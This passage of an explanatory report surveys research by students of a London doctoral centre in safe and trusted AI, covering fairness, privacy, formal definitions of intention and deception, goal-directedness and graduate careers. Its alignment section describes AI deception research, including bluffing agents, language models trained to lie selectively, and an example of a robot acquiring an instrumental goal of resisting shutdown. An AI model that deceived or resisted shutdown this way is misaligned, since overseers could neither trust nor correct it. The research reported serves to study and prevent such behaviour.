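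The simulation covers only one loan per borrower, so it doesn't show what would happen to a group over many years. The researchers had no data on what happens to people after a refusal, so someone whom the lender wrongly turns down counts as unharmed. The simulation also leaves out what borrowers do with the money, though owning a house may matter more to a family than 75 points on a credit score. The results show that a lender can meet demographic parity and still hurt the people the criterion is supposed to help, but given these limits, they don't show that demographic parity is bad for disadvantaged groups in general.

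In an interview with STAI CDT (2025), Jorgensen describes an alternative from the resulting thesis, cost-sensitive learning, which makes some mistakes count more than others during training. In the loan example, approving someone who will default could count twice as heavily as refusing someone who would repay, to match the 150 and 75 points. This should protect applicants from loans they can't repay, but it might also give fewer loans to a disadvantaged group.

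### Whether correcting bias is practical and lawful

Even a mitigation method that helps may be illegal. Waller, Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Mitigation Methods*, give the example of a company that uses a model to choose people for interview. Ten men and ten women apply, and the model picks four men and two women. The women's selection rate is half the men's, below the 80% that American regulators treat as acceptable. A mitigation method makes the rates equal by selecting three men and three women instead.

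One woman has now gained an interview and one man has lost his, both because of their sex. According to Waller and colleagues, British law generally forbids changing an outcome on the basis of a protected characteristic such as sex or race, with narrow exceptions known as positive action. American law has been more permissive, though affirmative action is heavily disputed there. The risk is greatest when places are limited, because the company can't give one person an interview without taking it from another.

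Deleting sex from the data would stop the model using it directly, but the model could still discriminate indirectly, because other information is often a proxy for a protected characteristic, as years of experience are for age.

Most methods also require data on each person's protected characteristics, which many organisations don't collect, sometimes because they wrongly believe the law forbids it. Many methods handle only one characteristic with two values, so a company that evens out the treatment of men and women may worsen racial disparities without noticing. A method that works on one dataset may also fail on another.

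Waller and colleagues respond to these problems with ten recommendations and a checklist for people who develop new methods. They also suggest putting more effort into explaining individual decisions, so that someone who knows the context can judge whether the reasons are fair. This seems sensible, since no formula is likely to capture every legal exception, but it requires faithful explanations, which are difficult to get from a complicated model.

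Their advice doesn't always fit with Jorgensen's results. They call equalised odds a suitable criterion for predicting who will repay a loan, yet in the 2022 simulation it turned a gain of 6.3 points for Black applicants into a loss of 4.2. Equalised odds requires the model to classify both groups equally well, whereas Jorgensen's measure tracks what happens to the borrowers afterwards. The two students also wrote a paper on the legal question with five others, *Investigating the Legality of Bias Mitigation Methods in the United Kingdom*.

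### Asking the people affected

Ina Kaleva, whose PhD is on teenagers' privacy, has also studied what adults tell chatbots about their sexual and reproductive health. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans aged 22 to 45, 14 of them women and four non-binary. All had asked a general-purpose chatbot about subjects such as contraception, the menopause or abortion. Half lived in states that ban abortion.

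Fifteen of them found the chatbots useful, and ten had made health decisions based on the answers, such as booking an appointment or changing their birth control. Most knew that the answers could be wrong, but four did not try to check them. One participant, who trusted the information, said "I don't ever sit there and question it". Another trusted "the Google ChatGPT" more, although OpenAI makes ChatGPT. The centre's newer definition of trust clearly rules out this kind of confidence.

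Participants thought chatbots posed a greater risk to their privacy than search engines, period-tracking apps or doctors, mainly because a conversation reveals so much. Most accepted the risk because the answers were useful. Abortion was the main exception, especially in states that ban it, where people feared prosecution. Few did much to protect themselves beyond holding back details or deleting conversations. Some had doubtful ideas about deletion, such as that closing the browser would erase a conversation.

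Kaleva and colleagues chose participants for variety, so these counts don't measure how common each view is among American women. But they suggest that a privacy setting may protect few people if it relies on users understanding where their data go. The researchers recommend that companies leave conversations out of model training by default, warn users when a conversation becomes sensitive, and offer health versions that comply with medical privacy law, though an interview study can't show whether these measures would work.

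Malik, Brandão and Coopamootoo (2025), in *Harvesting Perspectives*, interviewed farm workers about fruit-picking robots, focusing on privacy, inclusivity and safety. Malik says in STAI CDT's *Muhammad Malik Explores Worker Perspectives on Agricultural Robots* (2025) that many of these workers are migrants or seasonal labourers, and that designers rarely hear from them.

Farm workers' views could change what counts as a safe robot. An engineer might specify that the robot's arm must stop whenever a person comes within reach. A picker might agree but also want to know whether the robot's cameras record how fast each person works, or whether its warnings are in a language everybody on the farm can read. Verifying the robot against the engineer's specification would not reveal that these requirements were missing.

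### How much of this work is symbolic?

Little of this research is symbolic apart from the work on argumentation, in which a program reasons over explicit arguments and the attacks between them. Wachowiak ran a survey, Kaleva and Malik relied on interviews, Waller reviewed methods and laws, and Jorgensen used standard machine-learning models. Students could have done most of this research at a centre with no interest in logic, but it still fits the centre's plan, because King's included human-oriented AI among its six research areas in 2019.

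The theses give a similar impression. Only one of the ten on STAI CDT's list, Joseph Pober's "Towards Neuro-Symbolic Symbol Grounding", has the word "symbolic" in its title. Titles are a crude guide, since Patrick Henriksen's doesn't mention logic, even though his verifiers produce proofs. Still, the centre has clearly supported a much wider range of work than its founding claim suggests.

Research from outside the centre offers some support for the part of that claim about explanations. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) found that people want an explanation more when a robot's action surprises them, and that they prefer a short one giving the robot's intention and the relevant circumstances. A belief-desire-intention program is symbolic, and stores the robot's beliefs, its goals and what it has committed to doing. The researchers' algorithm can therefore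 look up the intention behind an action and the facts that led to it, and give the reason the program used. The researchers had not yet tested these explanations on real robots.

A neural network has no such list, so somebody has to reconstruct the reasons for its outputs and may get them wrong. Matt Barker, another of the centre's students, has worked on a version of this problem by translating plans from a learned model of the world into ordinary language.

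Jorgensen's results are also relevant to the founding claim, even though the method wasn't symbolic. Demographic parity is an exact mathematical statement, so a lender could prove that its software satisfies it for a known population of applicants. In the simulation, that proof would be correct, but Black applicants would still lose an average of 38 points.

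## What alignment research has come out of the centre?

Jorgensen's simulated lender is a small case of the problem of alignment, which means making AI systems, including ones more capable than today's, pursue what people intend. Alignment isn't one of the centre's six research areas, but some students worked on it, especially Francis Rhys Ward (joined 2020) and Matt MacDermott (joined 2021), both at Imperial.

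MacDermott told STAI CDT that alignment means creating artificial agents that act "in accordance with our values". Ward was interested in where reinforcement learning and game theory meet symbolic AI, according to STAI CDT's *Francis Rhys Ward*. The centre funded both of them, but it isn't solely responsible for their research. Ward's work on the risks of highly capable AI dates to 2019, before the PhD, according to *Francis Rhys Ward (Rhys)*, a profile from the alignment fellowship MATS. Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote several of the papers, had already developed the papers' main tool with other colleagues.

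### Causal influence diagrams

That tool is the causal influence diagram, which represents a decision as variables connected by arrows. Chance variables are facts that no agent in the diagram chooses. Decision variables are the agents' choices, and utility variables measure how well each agent does. An arrow into a chance or utility variable means that its value depends on the variable the arrow comes from. An arrow into a decision variable means that the agent knows the value of the variable the arrow comes from when it chooses.

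Henrik Åslund, another of the centre's students, co-wrote *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023), which gives a simple example with two agents. A defender has a 90% chance of being strong and is otherwise weak. It knows which it is, and either stands its ground or retreats. An attacker sees that choice, then attacks or holds off. The defender gets 2 points if it isn't attacked, plus 1 point if it stands its ground when strong or retreats when weak. The attacker gets 1 point for attacking a weak defender or sparing a strong one.

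In the diagram, arrows run from the defender's strength to the defender's decision, and from that decision to the attacker's. No arrow runs from the defender's strength to the attacker's decision, because the attacker can't see how strong the defender is. This makes bluffing possible. If the defender always stands its ground, the attacker should hold off, since the defender is probably strong. A weak defender then gets 2 points by bluffing. If it retreats, it reveals its weakness and gets only 1.

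### When does an agent intend an outcome?

It is natural to say that the weak defender means to prevent an attack, but researchers often avoid such language about AI because it is vague. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, tried to define intention precisely. Their basic idea is that an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have suited it just as well, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome.

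Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would destroy it.

The full definition has three conditions. An agent that follows policy $\pi$ intentionally causes an outcome if:

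1. the outcome belongs to a set $Y$ of outcomes, each in particular circumstances;
2. the agent could have followed another policy $\hat\pi$ that would do at least as well if the outcomes in $Y$ were guaranteed, or in symbols $\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_Y]$;
3. no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances would be enough.

Here $U$ is the agent's utility, and $U_Y$ is its utility when the outcomes in $Y$ are held at the values they have under $\pi$.

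The defender's bluff meets all three. A defender that always stands its ground averages $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 2 = 2.9$ points. One that honestly retreats when weak averages $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 1 = 2.8$. But if the attacker were certain not to attack a weak defender, the honest defender would earn 3 points, more than the 2.9 from bluffing. The defender therefore bluffs to prevent an attack when it is weak.

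The definition uses sets because people often act for several reasons at once. Alice might give to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her tax, even if she thinks none of these alone is worth the money. She intends all three. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but the third condition excludes this from what she intends because it plays no part in her decision.

An agent may intend an outcome in some circumstances but not in others, where the same outcome happens by luck. For example, a video app's algorithm might gain utility whenever the user keeps watching, including when the user has fallen asleep with the app on. The algorithm intends the watching it causes, but not the watching during sleep, which it can't influence. Ward and colleagues show that an earlier definition of intention, by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, wrongly counts only the sleeping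 user's watching as intended, because that is the best outcome for the algorithm.

The definition also covers steps towards a goal, which is the main reason it matters for alignment. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee may have to stop people from switching it off. If it were certain that nobody would switch it off, it could skip that step, so by this definition it intends to stay on, even though nobody gave it survival as a goal. Alignment researchers call such steps instrumental goals, and worry that very different final goals could lead a capable system to resist being switched off.

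Ward and colleagues proved that the diagram alone can rule out some intentions. An agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision to the outcome and on to its utility. No path leads from Alice's car to Bob's utility, so Bob can't have intended to destroy the car. A path doesn't prove intention, which also depends on the numbers.

### Testing trained systems

Intention in this sense depends on what the agent believes. If Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle, he didn't intend that death. It is hard to tell what a neural network believes, so Ward and colleagues also propose a test that uses only behaviour. The tester makes sure the outcome will happen whatever the system does, then checks whether the system acts differently. They prove that this test gives the same answer as the full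 definition for an agent that always finds the best policy, however its environment changes, and switches policies only when it gains by doing so.

They applied the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers put it directly in front of the trained agent, the agent carried on to the right, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, went for the coin wherever it was.

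They also tried the test on GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help.

In another trial they instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit and kept hinting if the user said "apple", but stopped if the user had already said "banana". When told that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey", which fits the definition of an instrumental goal.

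These are single conversations, without repeated trials or success rates, so they illustrate the test more than they measure GPT-4. One of them shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. On a naive reading, this means GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the extra sentence did more than guarantee the outcome. This problem affects tests of language models generally, because testers usually have to change the outcome by changing the text.

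### A definition of deception

Ward's thesis, which STAI CDT dates to 2025, is titled "AI Deception: Formalising and Evaluating Deception in AI Agents". An early step was Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, who defined when one agent has an incentive to deceive another. Ward and the same two colleagues, together with Everitt, then defined deception itself in a 2023 paper. As Sahbane and colleagues restate it, one agent deceives another about a statement if:

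1. the deceiver intentionally causes the other agent's decision;
2. the other agent falsely believes the statement;
3. the deceiver does not believe it.

Belief is also defined by behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had seen that the statement was true, and would have acted differently if it had seen that the statement was false.

When a weak defender stands its ground to make an attacker hold off, it deceives the attacker about its strength. The attacker holds off, as it would if it could see that the defender was strong, but it would attack if it could see that the defender was weak. It therefore falsely believes that the defender is strong, and the defender doesn't share that belief. A strong defender that does the same thing isn't deceiving anyone, because the attacker's belief is true. An adviser who passes on a mistake in good faith isn't deceiving anyone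 either, because the adviser believes it too.

Under the behavioural definition of belief, the defender has no belief about its own strength, because it stands its ground whether it is strong or weak. That satisfies the third condition, but most people would say that a bluffer knows they are weak.

Sahbane and colleagues tested two ways of preventing deception. The first, called path-specific objectives, removes the diagram's arrow from the defender's decision to the attacker's during training, so the defender has nothing to gain from bluffing. The second is a shield like Goodall's, but it checks a whole policy for deception in every possible circumstance and keeps an honest policy if the new one fails the check.

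Both methods produced honest defenders, while training without either produced the bluff. The methods gave different results in a second game, where one agent sees a number and the other has to bet on it. The first agent usually gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong bet. The shielded agent learned to report the number honestly. With the arrow removed, the agent learned nothing, because influencing the other player was its only way to score. Removing the arrow therefore prevents teaching and honest advice as well as lying.

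These were proofs of concept in single-round games against an opponent that never adapts. The shield has to check every circumstance, which would be impossible for a chatbot, and it needs an honest policy to start from.

Experiments on language models had to use looser tests. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes a 2023 study in which Ward and co-authors trained models to answer truthfully except on one topic, such as fruit. Larger models, models trained to follow instructions and models given more computation per answer were generally more consistent when a question was reworded, and better at confining their falsehoods to the chosen topic. Because the researchers trained the models to give false answers, the results show how well models can lie selectively, not how often they would lie without such training. In *Tall Tales at Different Scales*, a study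 that Ward supervised, Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues also treat consistent beliefs as an important part of agency, and leave a proper test of the models' intentions to later work.

Ward's *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) is more philosophical. It proposes three conditions for an AI system to count as a person: agency, an understanding of other minds, and self-awareness. It also raises the problem for alignment that a system able to reflect on its goals might change them. Ward, now research director of Arrow, a London non-profit, has since worked on how long a task AI models can complete without writing out their reasoning.

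### Agents that forget

An influence diagram with several agents is called a multi-agent influence diagram. Researchers had generally assumed that each agent in it remembers everything relevant it has seen and done. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) dropped that assumption, which is unrealistic for teams with poor communication and for programs that choose each action without a memory of earlier ones. According to STAI CDT, the paper won the best paper award at TARK 2023, a conference on rationality and knowledge.

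The paper separates two kinds of forgetting. A forgetful agent can't remember what it saw or chose earlier. An absent-minded agent can't even remember whether it has already made a choice. The standard example of absent-mindedness is a driver who passes two identical exits and gets 0 for taking the first, 4 for taking the second and 1 for driving past both. At each exit the driver can't tell which one it is, so the same rule has to apply at both. Driving on with probability $p$ each time earns on average

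$$4p(1-p) + p^2,$$

which is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3. Always turning off earns 0 and never turning off earns 1, so the driver does best by choosing at random.

With two agents, forgetting can make a stable outcome impossible. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Bob has to submit his choice in advance and confirm it on the day, by which time he has forgotten it. He loses if his two choices disagree.

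If Bob always chooses heads, Alice can exploit this, and he would do better to switch to tails. In the ordinary game he would avoid this by choosing at random. Here, if he tosses a fair coin at each step, his choices disagree half the time and he loses. So as long as Bob makes each random choice separately, there is no Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of policies that neither player could improve on alone.

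Bob can solve the problem by tossing a coin once before the game and following the result both times. Fox and colleagues represent the coin toss as a new variable with arrows to both of his decisions. The diagram then shows that the solution gives Bob information he didn't have before. He can't use this solution if he has no way to keep the result. Tossing a coin once and following the result each time doesn't help the absent-minded driver, who would then either always turn off or never turn off.

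### Measuring goal-directedness

Many arguments about AI risk assume that advanced systems will pursue goals, so it would be useful to measure how goal-directed a system is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that it is reasonable to say a system has a goal when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. The paper's measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better the goal predicts the system's behaviour than random guessing does.

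They first work out how an agent pursuing a utility function $U$ would behave at every level of skill. For each level they use the most random policy that achieves it, to avoid assuming anything else about the agent. They then take whichever of these policies, $\pi'$, best predicts the agent's actual policy $\pi$:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \text{what the agent sees}) - \log \tfrac{1}{n_D}\right)\right],$$

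where the sum covers the agent's decisions and $n_D$ is the number of options at decision $D$.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and can tell which way the cheese is. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction is an 80% chance of going that way. With natural logarithms, the score is

$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 = -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.$$

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts its behaviour just as well. MacDermott and colleagues note that one can give avoidance a negative score to distinguish it from pursuit.

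They tried the measure on a small grid where an agent must reach a goal beside a cliff while the wind sometimes blows it off course. The score fell towards zero as the agent chose more of its moves at random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal, even though the agent still behaved perfectly, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach the goal.

The score stayed high when they searched for the utility function that best explained the behaviour instead of using the real one. The agent always went to the nearest part of the enlarged goal, so it looked like an agent whose only goal was that part.

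MacDermott and colleagues also proved a result about instrumental goals. If an agent can affect next week's state of the world only through tomorrow's, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. Researchers can therefore look for signs of a long-term goal without waiting to see it achieved.

### Can behaviour reveal a goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections involve extreme cases. In a maze with no cheese, for example, every route is equally good, so a mouse wandering at random can't be told apart from one searching for cheese as well as it can. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that their goal-directedness score is zero whenever an agent can't affect the utility in question. Zero seems right if the score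 measures evidence of goal-directedness, because wandering in a maze with no cheese is no evidence either way.

Deciding which goal to test for is a harder problem. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, any food or anything yellow. If the only food in the maze is one yellow piece of cheese, these goals predict the same movements and get the same score. The CoinRun agent had the same ambiguity during training, when "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" led to the same behaviour. Moving the coin made it possible to tell the two goals apart, but a tester has to think of doing that. With a more capable system, the ambiguity might be between doing what people want and doing so only while they are watching.

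Goals are harder to infer when other agents are involved. If one mouse sees another walk away from the cheese, the other mouse may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, the first mouse has to reason about what the other thinks, possibly including what the other thinks about it. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculations quickly become impractical. They conclude that a score measures how well a particular model fits a system and doesn't reveal a goal inside it.

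MacDermott and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They say the score depends heavily on which variables the researcher chooses, and a low score doesn't prove that a system has no goal. Any system that behaves predictably scores the maximum for the "goal" of taking exactly the actions it takes, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would show very little. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment, as Ward's test does, might separate true goals from accidental ones, and that looking inside the network might eventually work better than watching its behaviour.

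Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that inspecting a model's internals will help either. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a separate program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about large models, because the networks were tiny and researchers usually study a network's activity while it works, not only its weights. Rajcic and Søgaard propose watching how agents behave in realistic simulations instead.

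The two sides disagree less than the critique's title suggests. Dennett's approach never required a goal to be an object inside the system, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful when researchers state their assumptions. The practical difficulty for safety is that a behavioural score is most informative about situations like those already tested, and the situations people worry about are often new.

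### Cooperation and social media

AI agents that each do what their owners want can still produce a bad result together. Suppose two companies' agents share an online service. If both use it moderately, each gains 3. If one floods it with requests while the other uses it moderately, the first gains 5 and the second nothing. If both flood it, each gains 1. Each agent gains more by flooding the service whatever the other does, so two agents that serve their owners will both flood it and gain 1 each instead of 3. Hussain's learning agents could settle on an outcome like this.

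Richard Willis, another of the centre's students, worked on cooperation between AI agents. In June 2025 Willis was due to begin a postdoctoral position on a project to evaluate how cooperatively systems of such agents behave, according to STAI CDT. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, funded the project. Dylan Cope, from the first cohort, studied how cooperative communication can emerge.

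Luke Thorburn researches recommender systems, the AI systems that already choose what a great many people see online. Thorburn told STAI CDT that the aim was to align these systems with society's interests, partly through computational social choice, the study of methods for combining many people's preferences.

Thorburn has worked with Aviv Ovadya at Harvard on "bridging systems", which reward content that people value across social or political divides. If one post gets 90 likes from one side of a dispute and 10 from the other, and a second post gets 45 from each, a system that counts total likes ranks the first post higher, by 100 to 90. A simple bridging rule might rank each post by the smaller of its two counts, which puts the second post ahead by 45 to 10.

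The rule removes writers' incentive to please only their own side. But somebody has to decide which divides count, and a post that both sides like can still be false. A small group with a justified complaint might also struggle to get attention if most other people don't care about it.

Thorburn presented a working paper on the idea at Berkeley in January 2023 and wrote a blog, *Understanding Recommenders*, with Jonathan Stray and Pri Bengani. Anna Gausen simulated large numbers of simple social media users to study how algorithms affect what spreads.

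### The workshops and the 2024 projects

Ward, MacDermott, Åslund, Cope and Nandi Schoots, students from three different cohorts, organised a Safe and Trustworthy AI workshop in 2022. STAI CDT reports that Ward, Åslund and Elizabeth Black helped to organise another in 2023.

Schoots's own research moved away from the centre's symbolic tradition. In 2021 Schoots presented a paper on the safety of inductive logic programming, in which a program learns logical rules from examples, and in 2025 finished a thesis called "Untangling Neural Networks". Jazon Szabo stayed closer to the tradition, writing papers on norms and on combining numerical and qualitative reasoning to align AI with human values, then a thesis on moral uncertainty.

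By 2024 some supervisors were offering alignment topics themselves. The centre's project list for that year's applicants included a project on using mechanistic interpretability to make language models reason more reliably. Another was on formal techniques for constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow a written set of principles. This fits the centre's older work on norms fairly well, although a principle such as "avoid causing harm" is much harder to state in logic than a rule about debt and income. The list's project on verifying autonomous agents was to cover agents that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

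A third project, STAI CDT's *Deceptive AI & Society*, examined what kind of cognitive processes an AI system would need to deceive as a human does, and how deception affects relations between people and machines. Ward's definition of deception, by contrast, leaves out cognitive processes so that researchers can test for deception from behaviour alone.

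## Where do its graduates go?

Ward, whose thesis was on deception, is one of ten students STAI CDT lists as having passed their viva, the oral exam at the end of a British PhD. Patrick Henriksen passed in 2023, four students in 2024, and five in 2025. The list is incomplete. Mackenzie Jorgensen and Avinash Kori also passed in 2025, according to interviews the centre published that summer, but neither was on the list in March 2026.

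### How many have finished

Other pages add six more names, bringing the total to at least 18. STAI CDT invited six former students to speak about their careers at its retreat in July 2026. One was Jorgensen, and the other five, who are not on the list, were Elfia Bezou-Vrakatseli, Benedikt Brückner, Alex Jackson, Madeleine Waller and Richard Willis. The centre called all six alumni, and the total assumes this means they had passed. The remaining name is Matt MacDermott, who completed a PhD at Imperial, according to his staff profile at Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy.

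| Year of entry | Students who joined | Known to have finished |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | At least 7 | 5 |
| 2020 | 11 | 5 |
| 2021 | At least 10 | 5 |
| 2022 | 14 | 0 |
| 2023 | 20 | 0 |
| Not confirmed | – | 3 |

The three in the last row are Jackson, Sophia Kalanovska and Joseph Pober. Kalanovska and Pober passed in 2024, so they must have been early entrants.

Comparing these 18 with all 62 or more entrants would be unfair, because the funding lasts four years. The 2022 cohort's funding ended only this autumn, and the 2023 cohort's runs until 2027. The first three cohorts had at least 28 members, so at most about two thirds of them are known to have finished. The others haven't necessarily dropped out or fallen behind, since the centre's own list omitted two of its 2025 graduates and may well have missed more.

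Some students took longer than four years. Henriksen passed soon after his funding would have ended, but Aamal Hussain and Jazon Szabo, from the same cohort, passed in 2024, and Hana Kopecka and Nandi Schoots in 2025. Part of the delay is the wait between handing in a thesis and defending it. Kori, who joined in 2021, was quicker and passed by August 2025.

The thesis list doesn't show which university each graduate attended. According to other pages, Brückner, MacDermott and Ward were at Imperial, and Bezou-Vrakatseli, Jackson and Jorgensen were at King's. Henriksen and Kori were probably at Imperial too. The universities of the other ten are unidentified, which leaves too little information for a useful comparison between Imperial and King's.

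### Ten confirmed destinations

The centre's news and the websites of employers and research organisations confirm what ten of the 18 did next. The table gives each person's most recent confirmed post.

| Graduate | PhD subject | Finished | Post | Sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrick Henriksen | Verifying, training and repairing neural networks | 2023 | Researcher at Safe Intelligence | Start-up |
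| Benedikt Brückner | Verifying neural networks | By July 2026 | Works at a start-up | Start-up |
| Avinash Kori | Getting AI to see a scene as separate objects | 2025 | Postdoctoral researcher at Imperial | University |
| Richard Willis | Cooperation between agents | By July 2026 | Postdoctoral researcher, funded by the AI Security Institute | University |
| Elfia Bezou-Vrakatseli | Arguments in ethical debates | By July 2026 | Postdoctoral researcher abroad | Probably a university |
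| Madeleine Waller | Bias in machine learning | By July 2026 | Postdoctoral researcher | Probably a university |
| Mackenzie Jorgensen | Fairness of classifiers | 2025 | Researcher at the Alan Turing Institute | Research institute |
| Francis Rhys Ward | Deception by AI | 2025 | Research director of Arrow | Non-profit |
| Matt MacDermott | Safe reinforcement learning | By 2026 | Associate Program Officer at Coefficient Giving | Philanthropic funder |
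| Alex Jackson | Teaching machines human values through dialogue | By July 2026 | Ran a research project funded by ARIA | Not stated |

Several of these are first jobs on short contracts. Kori said in *Avinash Kori on his research, PhD highlights and what’s next* (STAI CDT, 2025) that his EPSRC fellowship would last 12 months and that he would then apply for faculty posts and longer fellowships, so he may have moved on already.

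The other eight are Hussain, Kalanovska, Kopecka, Pober, Schoots, Szabo, Anna Gausen and Fabrizio Russo. Gausen co-wrote a report on the security risks of generative AI with a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, according to STAI CDT's *News*, and Kopecka held a fellowship at the Institute for Human Sciences. Both did this as students, so neither fact shows where they worked afterwards.

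### What ten people can show

The ten graduates in the table are far from a random sample. The centre chose its six speakers to talk to current students about careers, and it tends to publish an interview when someone has passed a viva or won a good post. Ward and MacDermott are easy to find because research organisations and funders publish staff profiles. A graduate who writes software for a bank has much less reason to appear on a public page, so the table probably overstates how many graduates stay in research.

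In July 2021 the centre told applicants that it couldn't say where its students went, because it had been running for only two years. Instead, it described what earlier King's and Imperial students in similar subjects had done. Some had become academics or joined AI start-ups, while others worked for large technology companies or led AI work at banks and management consultancies. The same answer was still on its application page for 2024 entry, by which time at least one of its students, Henriksen, had graduated. The centre doesn't appear to have published a breakdown of destinations since.

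None of the ten is known to work for a large technology company, a bank or a consultancy. The centre's graduates may differ from those earlier students, or graduates with such jobs may be harder to find.

Figures are available for the University of Edinburgh's centre in Biomedical AI, which recruited over the same five years. As of autumn 2025, 42% of its alumni had gone into industry, 42% into academia, 11% to research organisations and 5% into healthcare, according to *Alumni Destinations*, a page from its successor, the AI4BI CDT. The page doesn't include the number of alumni, but the smallest group that fits all four percentages is 19, split eight, eight, two and one, so the healthcare share may be a single graduate.

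In London, two of the ten confirmed graduates work for companies and four are probably at universities. Industry's share of these ten is much lower than in Edinburgh, but the eight missing people and Jackson could reverse that. If none of those nine went to a company, industry's share would be 2 out of 18, or 11%. If all nine did, it would be 11 out of 18, or 61%. The same calculation for universities gives a range of 22% to 72%. Edinburgh's 42% falls inside both ranges, so these figures can't show that the two centres differ.

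Even with complete figures, the comparison would need some care. Edinburgh's graduates have obvious employers outside universities, such as the drug companies Novartis and AstraZeneca, Genomics England and the National Health Service, while there is no industry of similar size for people who can verify a neural network.

When King's College London announced the centre in 2019, Michael Luck said it was an opportunity to support British industry as well as to train researchers. The two confirmed company jobs are both at start-ups. Without figures for all graduates, it is unclear whether industry has gained much more than that.

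### From verification to a start-up

Henriksen was working full-time at Safe Intelligence, a company spun out of Imperial, by December 2023, when the STAI CDT interviewed him. He expected to continue doing research there and to implement methods for making machine learning robust. He also co-authored his old group's 2025 paper on faster bounds.

Brückner studied industrial engineering and management in Karlsruhe, where he wrote his undergraduate thesis on how a company could best schedule its machines. He told SAIL, the research group at Imperial, that he knew little about AI safety or verification before he came across its papers. The papers appealed to him because they used optimisation, which he already liked, to prove things about AI models.

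By July 2026 he was at a start-up, which the centre doesn't name. He told current students how clients' needs shape research there and how this differs from academic work. One likely difference in verification is that a client already has a network, probably a large one, and wants to know whether it is safe to use. A doctoral student can choose a network small enough for a proof to be feasible, and can publish a method that takes an hour per picture.

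Some of Brückner's recent research is already related to such problems. He has worked on training networks to withstand more kinds of disturbance without losing their ordinary accuracy. One of his 2026 papers, for a workshop on AI in air transport, is about training models so that the background of an image doesn't affect their output. For instance, a system that recognises aircraft against a clear sky should still recognise them against cloud.

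### A postdoc on how AI assistants treat other people

Willis joined the project "Evaluating the Cooperative Behaviour of Systems of Generative Agents", led by Yali Du, one of the centre's supervisors. It was one of 20 projects funded by the AI Security Institute's Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme, according to STAI CDT's *Q&A with Richard Willis on his upcoming Postdoctoral role* (2025).

His example is an AI assistant that books a doctor's appointment. It could take the earliest slot for its user, or leave that slot for somebody who may be more seriously ill.

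Suppose a surgery has one appointment today and one next week, and two patients want to come in. Suppose also that waiting a week would cause 1 point of harm to the patient with a mild rash and 10 to the patient with a worsening infection. If both patients' assistants try to book today's appointment and each is equally likely to get it, the average harm is 5.5 points. If the assistant for the patient with the rash books next week's instead, the harm is always 1 point.

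But the assistant usually has no information about who else is waiting, and its user may not be pleased if it holds back. Willis was particularly concerned that competition would push developers to make assistants that put their own users first, however much that harmed everyone else. The project was meant to produce tests to show developers how their models handle such dilemmas. The tests could show that an assistant always takes the first slot, but they couldn't settle how much it ought to give up for strangers.

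Willis valued the freedom to explore different topics during his PhD, but said the work was fairly theoretical and sometimes felt remote from practical use. He also said that he had made friends through the centre but that his research had been "individual". This is only one student's experience, but he liked the centre, which makes his account useful evidence that training students in cohorts doesn't guarantee they will do research together.

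### An ARIA-funded project

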